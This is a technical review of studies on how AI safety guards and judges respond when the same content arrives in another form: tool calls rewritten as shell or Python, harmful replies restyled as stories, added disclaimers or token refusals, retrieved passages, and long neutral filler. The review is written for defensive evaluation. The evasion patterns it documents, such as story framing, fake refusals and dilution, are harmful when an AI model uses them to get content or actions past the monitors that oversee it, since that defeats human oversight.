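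*ToolRosetta* ran each guard only once per form, so it subtracts the matching placebo's flips from each new form's flips. Two hosted models, GLM 5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were so noisy that the paper reports only their placebo results.

The published counts add up only if the changes in recall and false-positive rate are simple differences from the original form, with no placebo subtracted. This matters for some of the smaller changes, such as the one in Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo. Recall rose by 3.4 points with Python code, but the wrapper placebo alone raised it by 3.7, so the new entry in the tool list could explain the whole increase.

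### General-purpose models

The paper counts eleven guards, but its results cover ten different models, apparently because it includes a second run of Gemini without the user's request. Half of the models are general-purpose. These received the assessment instructions from TS-Bench and returned scores for the request, possible outside attacks and the action.

Two of the guards are commercial models that the paper calls frontier guards. On AgentDojo, none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 1,220 verdicts changed in the Python, shell or prose form. Claude Sonnet 5 missed one more unsafe action in shell form, and its false-positive rate rose by 2.5 points. The largest change in either model's error rates was in Gemini's false-positive rate on AgentHarm, which changed by 3.4 points, or seven of 206 safe actions.

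Among the open-weight models, Qwen 3.8 27B's flip rate stayed within 0.2 points of the placebo's in both code forms. Llama 4 Maverick's flip rate was 2.6 to 3.6 points above the placebo's, but with code the flips largely cancelled out. Prose had a clearer effect, raising Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 6.9 points, although prose caused the fewest flips of any form overall.

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a general-purpose model and not the guard from Kim's experiments, became more permissive on AgentHarm. Its false-positive rate fell from 38% by 4.9 points with Python and 5.8 points with shell commands, while its recall hardly changed. The longer tool list may have caused some of this apparent improvement. The 5.8-point drop is only about 12 safe actions, while the wrapper placebo flipped roughly 55 of Nemotron's verdicts on the same set, and the paper's tables don't show in which direction.

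The recall figures for AgentHarm also seem to leave out borderline cases. They change in steps of about half a percentage point, which fits a total of roughly 205 unsafe actions rather than 512. Mou and colleagues labelled about 300 of the AgentHarm steps "controversial", and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say these count as unsafe. If the recall figures omit them, Nemotron could have let through more borderline actions without lowering its recall.

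A guard can be consistent across formats and still make many mistakes. Changing the format barely affected Qwen 3.8 27B, but the model wrongly blocked 35% of safe AgentDojo actions even in the original JSON. TS-Guard was much more sensitive to format, yet it blocked fewer of those safe actions, 29%, even in its worst format.

### More false alarms from specialised guards

The five specialised guards were trained for different jobs. TS-Guard (Mou and colleagues) and StepGuard (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) judge one action before it runs. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent judge records of whole runs, and Safiron judges plans, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt the input for these three.

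The table shows AgentDojo results for JSON calls and for the same calls converted to shell commands. The shell values are the original JSON values plus the changes published in *ToolRosetta*.

| Guard | Recall, JSON → shell | False-positive rate, JSON → shell | Balanced accuracy, JSON → shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 88% → 95% | 8% → 29% | 0.90 → 0.83 |
| StepGuard | 99% → 99% | 4% → 4% | 0.98 → 0.98 |
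| AgentDoG | 100% → 100% | 63% → 93% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% → 97% | 40% → 67% | 0.76 → 0.66 |
| Safiron | 31% → 66% | 16% → 63% | 0.57 → 0.51 |

No guard's recall fell. Safiron's rose by 34.9 points, at the cost of 411 newly blocked safe actions out of 868.

False alarms like these add up because an agent usually needs several steps to finish a task. TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. If its errors were independent, a harmless ten-step task would have a 44% chance of finishing without a false alarm at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. Real errors tend to cluster, so the difference would be less extreme. Still, people will want to switch off a guard that interrupts most long tasks.

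The longer tool list can't explain much of TS-Guard's increase. The wrapper placebo flipped about 46 of TS-Guard's verdicts on AgentDojo. Even if all 46 were safe actions that it newly blocked, they would account for only 5 of the 21 points.

The result also doesn't look like the guard's usual instability. Zheng and colleagues measured how often TS-Guard's predictions flipped and found a rate of 8.6 on unsafe examples and 0.7 on safe ones. The shell form instead changed more verdicts on safe actions (24%) than on unsafe ones (8%).

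### A lower threshold or worse judgement?

A lower threshold can reduce balanced accuracy, so the fall in TS-Guard's balanced accuracy from 0.903 to 0.829 doesn't prove Demirkiran and Ernstberger's claim that the guard got worse at telling safe from unsafe. The verdicts that changed provide a better check. In shell form, TS-Guard blocked about a quarter of the safe actions it had previously let through, but also about 60% of the unsafe actions it had previously missed. The new flags still fell mostly on unsafe actions, which is consistent with the guard simply becoming more cautious. TS-Guard chooses between three labels and the study has no finer score for it, so the two forms can't be compared at the same false-positive rate.

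The evidence of worse judgement is much stronger for Safiron. It blocked 56% of the safe actions it had previously let through and caught 52% of the unsafe ones it had previously missed. Flagging extra actions at random would have worked slightly better.

Safiron's baseline is also the most doubtful. Its recall on the original AgentDojo steps was 31% in *ToolRosetta*, but Mou and colleagues measured 56% on the same benchmark. The adapted input may have contributed to both its low recall and its 47-point jump in false alarms. TS-Guard's original recall, by contrast, was within two points of the figure from Mou and colleagues. AgentDoG seems to be weak on this task, since Zheng and colleagues found it only 53.7% accurate on AgentDojo, close to the roughly 55% that *ToolRosetta*'s figures imply. TS-Guard's 21-point change is therefore the best evidence for a large format effect, even though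 Safiron's 47-point jump is larger.

### Python, other test sets and StepGuard

Python code had a smaller effect than shell commands. Compared with JSON, it raised the false-positive rate on AgentDojo by 5.3 points for TS-Guard, 18.7 for AgentDoG, 13.4 for ShieldAgent and 5.1 for Safiron. TS-Guard's recall also rose by 6.0 points, so its balanced accuracy stayed about the same. Safiron did better with Python than with JSON because its recall rose by 15.3 points. Writing the call in prose raised TS-Guard's recall by 4.3 points with no net change in false positives.

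The paper attributes the difference between Python and shell to syntax, but the name of the tool changes too. A guard might be more likely to flag any call to a tool named execute_bash, whatever the command. The wrapper placebo doesn't rule this out, because it only lists the Python tool, and the agent never calls it. Putting the same shell command into a tool with a neutral name would separate the two causes.

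On AgentHarm, the shell form raised false-positive rates by 11 to 17 points for the same four guards. The increases may be smaller partly because some of these guards' rates had little room to rise. AgentDoG, for example, already blocked 88% of the safe actions in AgentHarm.

TS-Guard's largest increase, 37.8 points, was on a third set called ASB, where its recall rose by only 1.5 points. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on three of ASB's subject areas and kept the other seven for testing, so ASB was the test set closest to its training data. Gemini, the only other guard that Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran on ASB, showed no effect.

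StepGuard's false-positive rate changed by no more than half a point in shell form on either AgentDojo or AgentHarm. Its verdicts flipped slightly more often than with the placebo, by 1.1 points on AgentDojo and 3.6 on AgentHarm, but the flips cancelled out. Like TS-Guard, it learned from JSON calls, so training on JSON can't by itself explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe actions with the same history, and added harmless tasks that used the same tools, to stop it from treating a tool's name as a sign of danger. That may have helped, but one stable guard out of five isn't enough to tell.

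Other work describes similar false alarms on harmless commands. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) analyses the mistakes of AGrail, a text-based guard. Two were missed harmful steps, 15 were false alarms on commands that listed or counted files, and another 15 were false alarms on commands that searched logs or error messages. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a program that searched commands for forbidden strings blocked a documentation edit because the text quoted one of them. Neither source compares the same action in two formats, so the guards might have blocked JSON versions too. But both show that guards can raise false alarms on text that only looks like a dangerous command.

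### The agent's stated reason

Dropping the "Thought" line changes the form and also removes information. For most general-purpose models, this had a larger effect than rewriting the call as code. On AgentDojo, Llama 4 Maverick had 8.7 points more flips than the placebo when the line was dropped, and 2.6 points more with either code form.

The effect of removing the stated reason depended on the guard. On AgentDojo, removing it lowered Claude Sonnet 5's false-positive rate by 3.2 points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger explain that the stated reason often repeats the attacker's planted instruction, which could make a safe action look suspicious. AgentDoG's false-positive rate rose by 11.9 points, perhaps because the input no longer included an innocent explanation for the safe actions. StepGuard's verdicts changed no more often than with the placebo.

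The request-blind control tests whether a guard infers the agent's intent from its stated reason. It runs Gemini on the full and shortened actions without the user's request. Without the request, removing the stated reason lowered recall on AgentHarm by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4), but it caused no loss when Gemini could read the request. So Gemini seems to infer intent from the stated reason when the request is missing. The code forms had no clear effect on Gemini even without the request. Since the control covers only Gemini, it can't explain why the specialised guards reacted to shell commands.

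### Turning the code back into a call

A parser of about forty lines can extract the tool's name and arguments from the Python and shell forms in *ToolRosetta* and rebuild the original JSON call before the guard receives it. The guard then gets the same input for all three formats, so the format cannot affect its result.

This works because each string contains exactly one call with its values written out. A coding agent might instead produce something like this:

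```
for day in range(2):
    reserve_table(restaurant=places[day])
```

There is no single JSON call to restore here, and the parser can't tell which restaurants the agent will book without knowing what "places" contains. The prose form is out of reach too, since no fixed rule can turn a free sentence back into a call. (Restoring a standard form is a more general remedy, with its own evidence.)

Even a correctly parsed command may not be the one that runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) replayed 7,491 Bash calls from Claude Code that were exposed to changes on their way to the shell, and 12% of them changed. A guard that checks the string before such a change can approve one action while the computer performs another. On Linux, commands that the agent's software passed to the shell as an argument arrived intact.

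Demirkiran and Ernstberger have a commercial interest in this area because their employer makes software that checks agents' actions against a policy before they run (Kontext, 2026). However, they fixed their protocol before testing the rewritten actions and released their code and the result for every step.

### Skill with structured data

An earlier study hints that reading structured text is a large part of these guards' job. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 records of agents' runs. They edited successful runs to introduce one of twelve problems, such as a planted instruction or a leaked password, and then compared the models' scores with results on other benchmarks.

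Scores on *TraceSafe* had a correlation of 0.80 with scores on a test of spotting false statements in text based on structured data, 0.63 with coding skill, and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Chen and colleagues argue that a guard has to understand nested JSON before it can recognise a threat inside it.

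The choice of problems probably explains part of this. Seven of the twelve are errors such as an invented tool name, a missing data type or an outdated version of a tool. Finding them takes careful reading of JSON but little judgement about harm. The jailbreak test measures how well a model resists manipulation, which is a different skill from recognising harm in someone else's actions.

Chen and colleagues also didn't change the format of any record, so their correlation can't show whether better JSON skills would make a guard less sensitive to shell commands. StepGuard and AgentDoG give some reason to doubt that they would. Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the version of AgentDoG they tested was built from the same model. If *ToolRosetta* also used that version, two guards that started with identical skills ended up with false-positive rates of 4% and 93%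 on the same shell commands.

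## Harmful replies rewritten as bullet points, news or stories

A program can turn a tool call into shell code and check that the original call is still recoverable. Ordinary prose allows no such check, so researchers usually change its form by asking a language model to rewrite it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) did this with chatbot replies and tested four safety classifiers on the results. Rewriting the replies as bulleted lists hardly changed how many unsafe ones the classifiers missed, but rewriting them as stories made three of the four miss more than before, including one that missed three times as many.

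### The rewritten replies

The four classifiers were ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and a fine-tuned Llama 2 classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. All four date from 2024, so this is an early result about classifiers of that time.

The replies came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. It includes 300 replies that three human annotators labeled safe or unsafe by majority vote. Eiras and colleagues drew 100 of these at random, 50 unsafe and 50 safe.

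Mistral Nemo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, rewrote every reply in three styles. The instructions specified a "bullet point list with at least 3 points", a formal news tone and a storytelling narrative. In each case, the model had to keep the original's meaning, keywords and information. Only the bullet points are a layout like those in the earlier experiments, because the news and story styles change the wording by design.

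Human labels for the rewritten replies, assigned without seeing the original labels, matched the originals at a rate of 1.0 for bullets, 0.99 for news and 1.0 for stories, so rewriting a reply in any of these formats rarely, if ever, changed its label.

### Missed unsafe replies

The table gives false-negative rates, with the change from the original replies in brackets.

| Classifier | Original | Bullets | News | Story |
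|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.14 (+0.02) | 0.24 (+0.12) | 0.36 (+0.24) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 (−0.02) | 0.52 (+0.02) | 0.70 (+0.20) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 (−0.02) | 0.04 (0) | 0.02 (−0.02) |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 (0) | 0.02 (0) | 0.12 (+0.10) |

With 50 unsafe replies, each one is worth 0.02. The changes for bullets therefore amount to one more miss for HarmBench, one fewer for ShieldGemma, one fewer for Llama Guard 3 and no net change for WildGuard. With stories, HarmBench missed 12 more replies, ShieldGemma 10 more and WildGuard 5 more, while Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer. (The paper's text puts WildGuard's increase at 0.12, but that is the new rate. Its table has the rate rising from 0.02 to 0.12, an increase of 0.10.)

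Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because they ran the classifiers at temperature 0, which removes random sampling from a model's output. But the results still depend on which 100 replies they happened to draw. A sign test can address this by counting the flips in each direction and calculating how often a split that lopsided would occur if both directions were equally likely.

The paper gives only totals, so the number of replies that flipped between caught and missed can only be given as a range. For HarmBench on stories, the weakest evidence would come from 18 replies going from caught to missed and 6 going the other way, which gives p ≈ 0.02. If all the flips went the same way, p is below 0.001. HarmBench's result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. ShieldGemma's p-value could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.15, and WildGuard's is between 0.06 and 0.13. Those two increases may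 well be real, but the published numbers don't establish it.

The bullet result is consistent with no effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Even if none of the 50 unsafe replies had flipped, the true flip rate could be as high as about 6%. The result does count against the idea that bullets generally keep guards from detecting harm. Llama Guard 3 as released caught 49 of the 50 bulleted replies, whereas the versions that Kim fine-tuned on bullets caught only about a quarter of a different set of bulleted texts.

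### Fewer false alarms on stories

Because half of the replies were safe, the experiment also measured false positives.

| Classifier | Original | Bullets | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The three classifiers that missed more unsafe stories also raised fewer false alarms on safe ones. Llama Guard 3 caught one more unsafe reply and wrongly flagged three more safe ones. The story format seems to have at least partly shifted the classifiers' operating points, making three more lenient overall and Llama Guard 3 slightly stricter.

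A measure called d′ gives a rough idea of how much of the change is due to leniency:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve. If a guard's scores for safe and unsafe replies follow two bell curves of equal width, d′ stays the same when the threshold moves and falls when the guard gets worse at telling the two apart. For ShieldGemma, d′ was 1.28 on the original replies and 1.23 on the stories, so its ten extra misses are almost exactly what a higher threshold would produce. HarmBench's d′ fell from 1.95 to 1.44, which suggests that it also got worse at separating safe from unsafe replies, but with 50 replies of each kind, a fall of that size could be chance.

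All four classifiers were slightly more accurate with bullets, which Eiras and colleagues describe as a positive effect. HarmBench classified two more replies out of 100 correctly, and the others one more each. HarmBench and WildGuard improved because they raised fewer false alarms, not because they detected harm better.

### What else the rewriting model changed

The paper prints one reply in its original form and as a story. The original already contains a numbered list with bold headings and, as printed, breaks off in the middle of a word. The story is nearly three times as long, has a proper ending, and adds scenery, a character and a line of dialogue. If a guard missed this story, the cause might be the narrative form, the figurative vocabulary, the length or the added description diluting the harmful content.

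The example also raises a doubt about the bullet test. If many of the original replies were already lists, turning them into bullets changed little, so the effects should be small. The paper doesn't report how many were lists. A reply that was one short refusal would have needed new material to fill three points.

Human relabelling protects against only some of these problems, because it confirms that an unsafe reply is still unsafe but not that it is equally harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of safety judges, uses a five-point scale and counts level 3 and above as harmful. Full compliance with a harmful request is level 5, and compliance that tries to reframe the request as hypothetical or fictional is level 4. A reply rewritten as a story could therefore drop a level and still be labelled harmful. If a guard's threshold is higher than the annotators' was, some of its new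 misses might be a reasonable response to milder text.

The original replies may also have been unusually easy for these guards to classify. Eiras and colleagues point out that JailbreakBench draws partly on HarmBench's data, and that the other three classifiers came out after the dataset and may have been trained on it or similar data. Any rewriting would make the replies less like that training data. This can't fully explain the extra misses on stories unless the bulleted versions stayed much closer to the original wording, because otherwise bullets should have caused some extra misses too.

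### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how a rewriting model's side effects can create a false result. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change whether it began with a vowel, with instructions to alter nothing else. A reward model, which scores text to train chatbots, scored each version.

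When GPT-4o rewrote one review to remove its opening vowel, it also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the originals with the rewrites would therefore have suggested that the reward model penalises opening vowels, even though the first letter should make almost no difference to the score.

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its starting condition, and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the text still had no typing errors and its score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel was then close to zero, as it should be.

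Reber and colleagues tested reward models and a sentiment classifier, not guards, but the same comparison is possible with verdicts. Counting "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, and averaging over all the replies, the two estimates would be:

single rewrite = verdict(story) − verdict(original)

double rewrite = verdict(story) − verdict(story rewritten as plain text)

The double rewrite assumes that its side effects are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature under study. Correcting typing errors fits the first assumption well. Stories fit it less well, because a model is likely to add imagery when it turns a reply into a story and remove it when it turns the story back. The method would then count the imagery as part of the effect of stories, which is correct only if the tester's definition of a story includes imagery.

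*Know Thy Judge* has no second rewrite, but its bulleted versions are a rough substitute because Mistral Nemo wrote those too. The stories caused 11 more misses than the bulleted versions for HarmBench, 11 more for ShieldGemma, 5 more for WildGuard and no more for Llama Guard 3. These gaps are about as large as those between the stories and the originals. The increase must therefore come from something Nemo did when writing stories but not lists, rather than from passing text through Nemo in general.

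The result could still be peculiar to Nemo's storytelling. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested language models that detect fake news on articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in four styles. Objective and neutral versions barely affected the detectors' calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Sensational and emotional versions made calibration much worse and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value. The paper notes that all the rewrites came from one model, whose sensational writing may be especially uniform. Nemo's printed story is also heavily ominous in style, and the guards might have handled stories by a different model or a human novelist better or worse.

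### Replies and prompts

The results for replies may not carry over to prompts. An unsafe prompt may only ask for the harmful material that an unsafe reply contains, so a guard has different evidence in each case. Eiras and colleagues also restyled only the replies. A classifier that reads the user's request as well would still have received it in its original wording, which could have reduced the effect of the restyling.

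Most research on prompt style measures whether a chatbot complies, not whether a guard flags its answer. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful requests and added an instruction about the form of the answer. Across 36 chatbots, asking for a list raised compliance by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and asking for a news story raised it by 13.4. Lists had the smallest effect of the six styles tested, which resembles the result for guards. But a chatbot's reaction to a request for a list is weak evidence of how a guard would judge one, because answering a harmful request and failing to flag the answer are separate failures.

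Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify whether each chatbot had complied. If GPT-4o missed harm in news stories, as HarmBench's classifier seems to, the true increase in compliance would be larger than the published one. Xiao and colleagues repeated their main analysis, on requests from existing benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard as graders and found similar trends. This makes a problem with one grader less likely but doesn't rule out a weakness that all three share.

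### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on guards released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-4o-Mini to rewrite 300 replies in ten ways, such as making them formal, conversational, shorter or longer, or putting the verdict at the beginning or the end. Six general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether each version was safe.

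The judges nearly always gave the different versions of a reply the same safety verdict. Agreement was substantially lower once Vishnubhotla and colleagues corrected for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The correction matters because the replies gave advice on subjects such as finance, and most of the judges called nearly all of them safe. A judge that labelled 99% of replies safe at random would give two versions of a reply the same verdict 98% of the time. High raw agreement on these replies is therefore weak evidence that style doesn't affect a judge's verdicts.

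This study can't replace a repeat of the earlier one because it had no bulleted or story versions and no dedicated guard judging the replies. It also had no human safety labels, so a changed verdict could have been a new mistake or the correction of an old one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* does have human labels, for 6,642 replies, and found that the accuracy of four judges varied with the model that had written the reply. Two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, also appear in *Know Thy Judge*. This fits the idea that style affects guards, since chatbots differ in style, but chatbots also differ in what they disclose and how competently they answer. Annotators labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged, which made the sample difficult because every safe reply in it had already caused a false alarm.

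*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) presents evidence that newer guards can change their verdicts when text is paraphrased. *Style Over Substance* (2026) avoids the problems of rewriting by leaving each reply intact and adding text around it.

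## Unchanged text with other text placed around it

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues added a sentence or two before or after chatbot replies, without altering the replies, and checked whether safety judges' verdicts changed. Most judges' verdicts barely changed. But one addition made GPT-4o-mini pass a fifth of the harmful replies it had caught before, and another made Llama Guard 4 pass an eighth of those it had caught. In separate work, Wikipedia passages placed next to harmful questions changed up to 24% of a guard's verdicts.

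### Same text, different message

A byte-by-byte check confirmed that the replies were identical in all 2,700 versions with added text. But adding text differs from changing the serialisation, because an added sentence usually has a meaning of its own, unlike a hyphen or a bracket.

In the Lisbon conversation, the chatbot gives the directions "Take the metro to Cais do Sodré, then the train." Adding "Have a wonderful trip!" changes only the tone, while adding "These directions date from 2009" changes how far a traveller should trust the same directions. Zhou and colleagues call the first kind of addition "tone-only" and the second "claim-adding".

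Sometimes a guard should change its verdict because of added text. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges 194 prompts that contained slang or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 scores by an average of 6 points out of 100. A guard that ignored all surrounding text would not have improved. A tester who adds a claim therefore has to show that it shouldn't affect the label.

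### Nine additions and eight judges

*Style Over Substance* took its 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, from JailbreakBench's public records of attacks on four older chatbots. Six additions made harmful replies sound safer: a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics, a mock block of reasoning, a moralising close, an educational context and a token refusal. Three made refusals sound more dangerous: a lecture, a preamble naming harmful topics and a false statement that the reply complies. The educational context, token refusal, preamble and false statement add claims, while the other five additions change only the tone.

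The judges were a keyword-matching program, GPT-4o-mini with two different grading prompts, three other general-purpose models, and two guards, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The flip rate counts only new errors:

flip rate = replies judged correctly alone but wrongly with the addition / replies judged correctly alone

To measure the noise floor, Zhou and colleagues ran each original reply three times and counted the replies that didn't get the same verdict every time. Three runs have more chances to disagree than two, so this is a fairly strict baseline for judging a single flip. Llama Guard 4's provider didn't allow repeat runs of the original replies, so the model's noise floor comes from repeated runs on replies with added text.

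The table shows the noise floor and the largest flip rate that any one addition of each type caused, in percent.

| Judge | Noise floor | Largest tone-only effect | Largest claim-adding effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
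| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The token refusal had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, and the educational context had the largest on Llama Guard 4. The published counts imply that GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 97% to 78% and Llama Guard 4's from 92% to 81%. No addition had an effect above the noise floor on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b or DeepSeek-Chat, but DeepSeek-Chat's result is less impressive because its noise floor was so high.

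The keyword program, included as a sanity check, flagged every refusal it had previously passed once the false statement of compliance was placed first. The paper describes the program as passing any reply that contains a stock refusal phrase. The refusals still contained those phrases, so the program must also use another rule.

### Tone-only and claim-adding text

The five tone-only additions had an average flip rate of 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4 and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. The four additions that made claims averaged 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4.

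Very few additions account for that gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the token refusal accounts for all of it, because the other three claims flipped only 0.8% to 1.9% of verdicts, less than the tone-only average. Both claims placed before harmful replies flipped many of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, while the two placed before refusals flipped hardly any. So adding a claim doesn't reliably mislead a judge, and the effect depends heavily on the claim's content.

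The evidence for tone-only effects is much weaker. The largest effect came from the reflection on ethics. With it added, GPT-4o-mini missed 14 harmful replies it had previously caught and caught 5 it had previously missed. The difference was not significant in an exact McNemar test, which is a sign test on these flips. Zhou and colleagues describe the harmful tone-only effects as suggestive.

Some tone-only additions improved detection. With the moralising close, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies it had previously missed and still caught all those it had caught before, which raised its recall from 92% to 98%. The flip rate for this addition is 0.0% because that rate doesn't count corrections. The label "tone-only" is debatable here, since the close warns that the content is dangerous, which gives a judge a useful hint. Zhou and colleagues didn't add the close to refusals, so it might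 also increase false alarms.

### Is the judge at fault?

Two annotators reviewed 100 flips and confirmed 90 as judge errors, including all 44 on harmful replies. The other ten were supposed refusals that contained harmful material. However, about half the sample came from the keyword program, and the annotator who labelled every item was one of the paper's authors.

The two grading prompts provide better evidence. The general prompt already told GPT-4o-mini to judge content rather than tone, and warned it about replies that refuse and then comply. The shorter content-only prompt told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to look only for specific, usable harmful content. Adding the token refusal flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts with the general prompt and 1.7% with the content-only prompt. The model, the replies and the added refusal were the same, so the difference must come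 from the instructions.

The content-only prompt doesn't seem to have simply made the model stricter. The figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that, without any additions, both prompts caught at least 95% of the harmful replies and flagged between 11% and 15% of the refusals. Strictness was a possible explanation because *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that grading prompts with the same meaning but different wording produced different rates of "harmful" verdicts.

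Repeated runs show that the flips were mostly systematic. With the educational context, Llama Guard 4 gave the wrong verdict on all three runs for 11.9% of replies, almost the same as its single-run flip rate of 12.3%. GPT-4o-mini was less consistent, giving different verdicts across runs for 10.0% of replies with the token refusal, compared with 0.5% of the originals. But a majority vote over three runs lowered its flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

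The effect also depends on the reply being judged. The token refusal flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from the chatbot Vicuna, but only 8% on replies from GPT-4. Neither of the two vulnerable judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, flipped any verdicts on replies about malware, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that judges are most reliable on code-like text. This is weak evidence, because there were only 17 such replies for GPT-4o-mini and 15 for Llama Guard 4. If each judge had flipped on malware at its average rate, there would still have been no flips about 2% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and about 14% of the time for Llama Guard 4. Malware was also only one of ten categories that could have shown this pattern.

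Refusals had a similar effect on older models. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models to compare an answer with the same answer preceded by an apology for not responding. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic version as safer. It may have learned to associate apologies with safety because they often accompany safe replies in training data. Command R, however, tended to prefer the version without the apology.

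### Retrieved documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A guard that checks the full prompt therefore also checks these passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the added passages affect Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, given similar instructions.

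As input guards, the models judged 6,795 harmful questions, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages. As output guards, they judged 54,179 replies that eight chatbots gave to those questions. The question and reply stayed the same, and only the presence of the passages shown with the question changed.

She and colleagues define the flip rate more broadly than Zhou and colleagues do:

flip rate = items whose verdict differs between the two versions / all items

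This version needs no safety labels, but it counts corrections as well as new errors. She and colleagues therefore also report negative flips, in which a correct verdict becomes wrong.

| Test | Average flip rate | Range across guards | Share of flips that were negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guards, harmful questions | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Input guards, safe questions | about 14% | not given | 33% |
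| Output guards, replies to harmful questions | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

Most of the input guards' flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", on both harmful and safe questions. This raised the false-negative rate on harmful questions by an average of 7.3 points, but it also corrected false alarms on safe ones. The passages therefore lowered both recall and the false-positive rate, much as a higher threshold would. She et al. call this a benign-context bias. The drop in false alarms would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the 1,569 safe questions came from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms.

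For most guards, one passage caused almost as many flips as ten, so She and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause. But adding a passage also meant adding an instruction to answer from the documents. They didn't test that instruction without any passages, so it may have caused some of the flips. They also don't report how many flips random variation alone would cause. It could explain part of the lowest flip rates, around 3%, but hardly a rate of 24%.

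The passages' relevance had a modest effect. When unrelated passages replaced the relevant ones, four of the five output guards flipped their verdicts 1.4 to 2.6 points less often. Among the input guards, Llama Guard 4 flipped more often with unrelated passages and Llama Guard 3 less often.

New instructions helped less here than with GPT-4o-mini. When She et al. told the guards to ignore retrieved passages and judge only the question or the reply, the flip rate fell slightly for all five output guards and three of the five input guards. For four of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors.

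### Large amounts of neutral text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short labelled items inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell by 50 points. Llama Guard 4's recall dropped from 55.5% to 7.3%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's dropped from 83.7% to 68.9%.

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the same space with copies of the unsafe item. Recall fell by only 18 points, compared with 51 points when the filler was neutral text. Most of the loss therefore comes from the unsafe part making up a smaller share of the input. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar pattern in general-purpose models, which identified less of the harmful content as the number of harmless sentences grew.

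Llama Guard 4, at least, became worse at telling harmful text from safe text as the text grew longer, as well as more lenient. Its false-positive rate fell from 7.4% to 1.4%, and its d′, which measures how well it separates the two, fell from about 1.6 to 0.7. A higher threshold alone wouldn't change d′.

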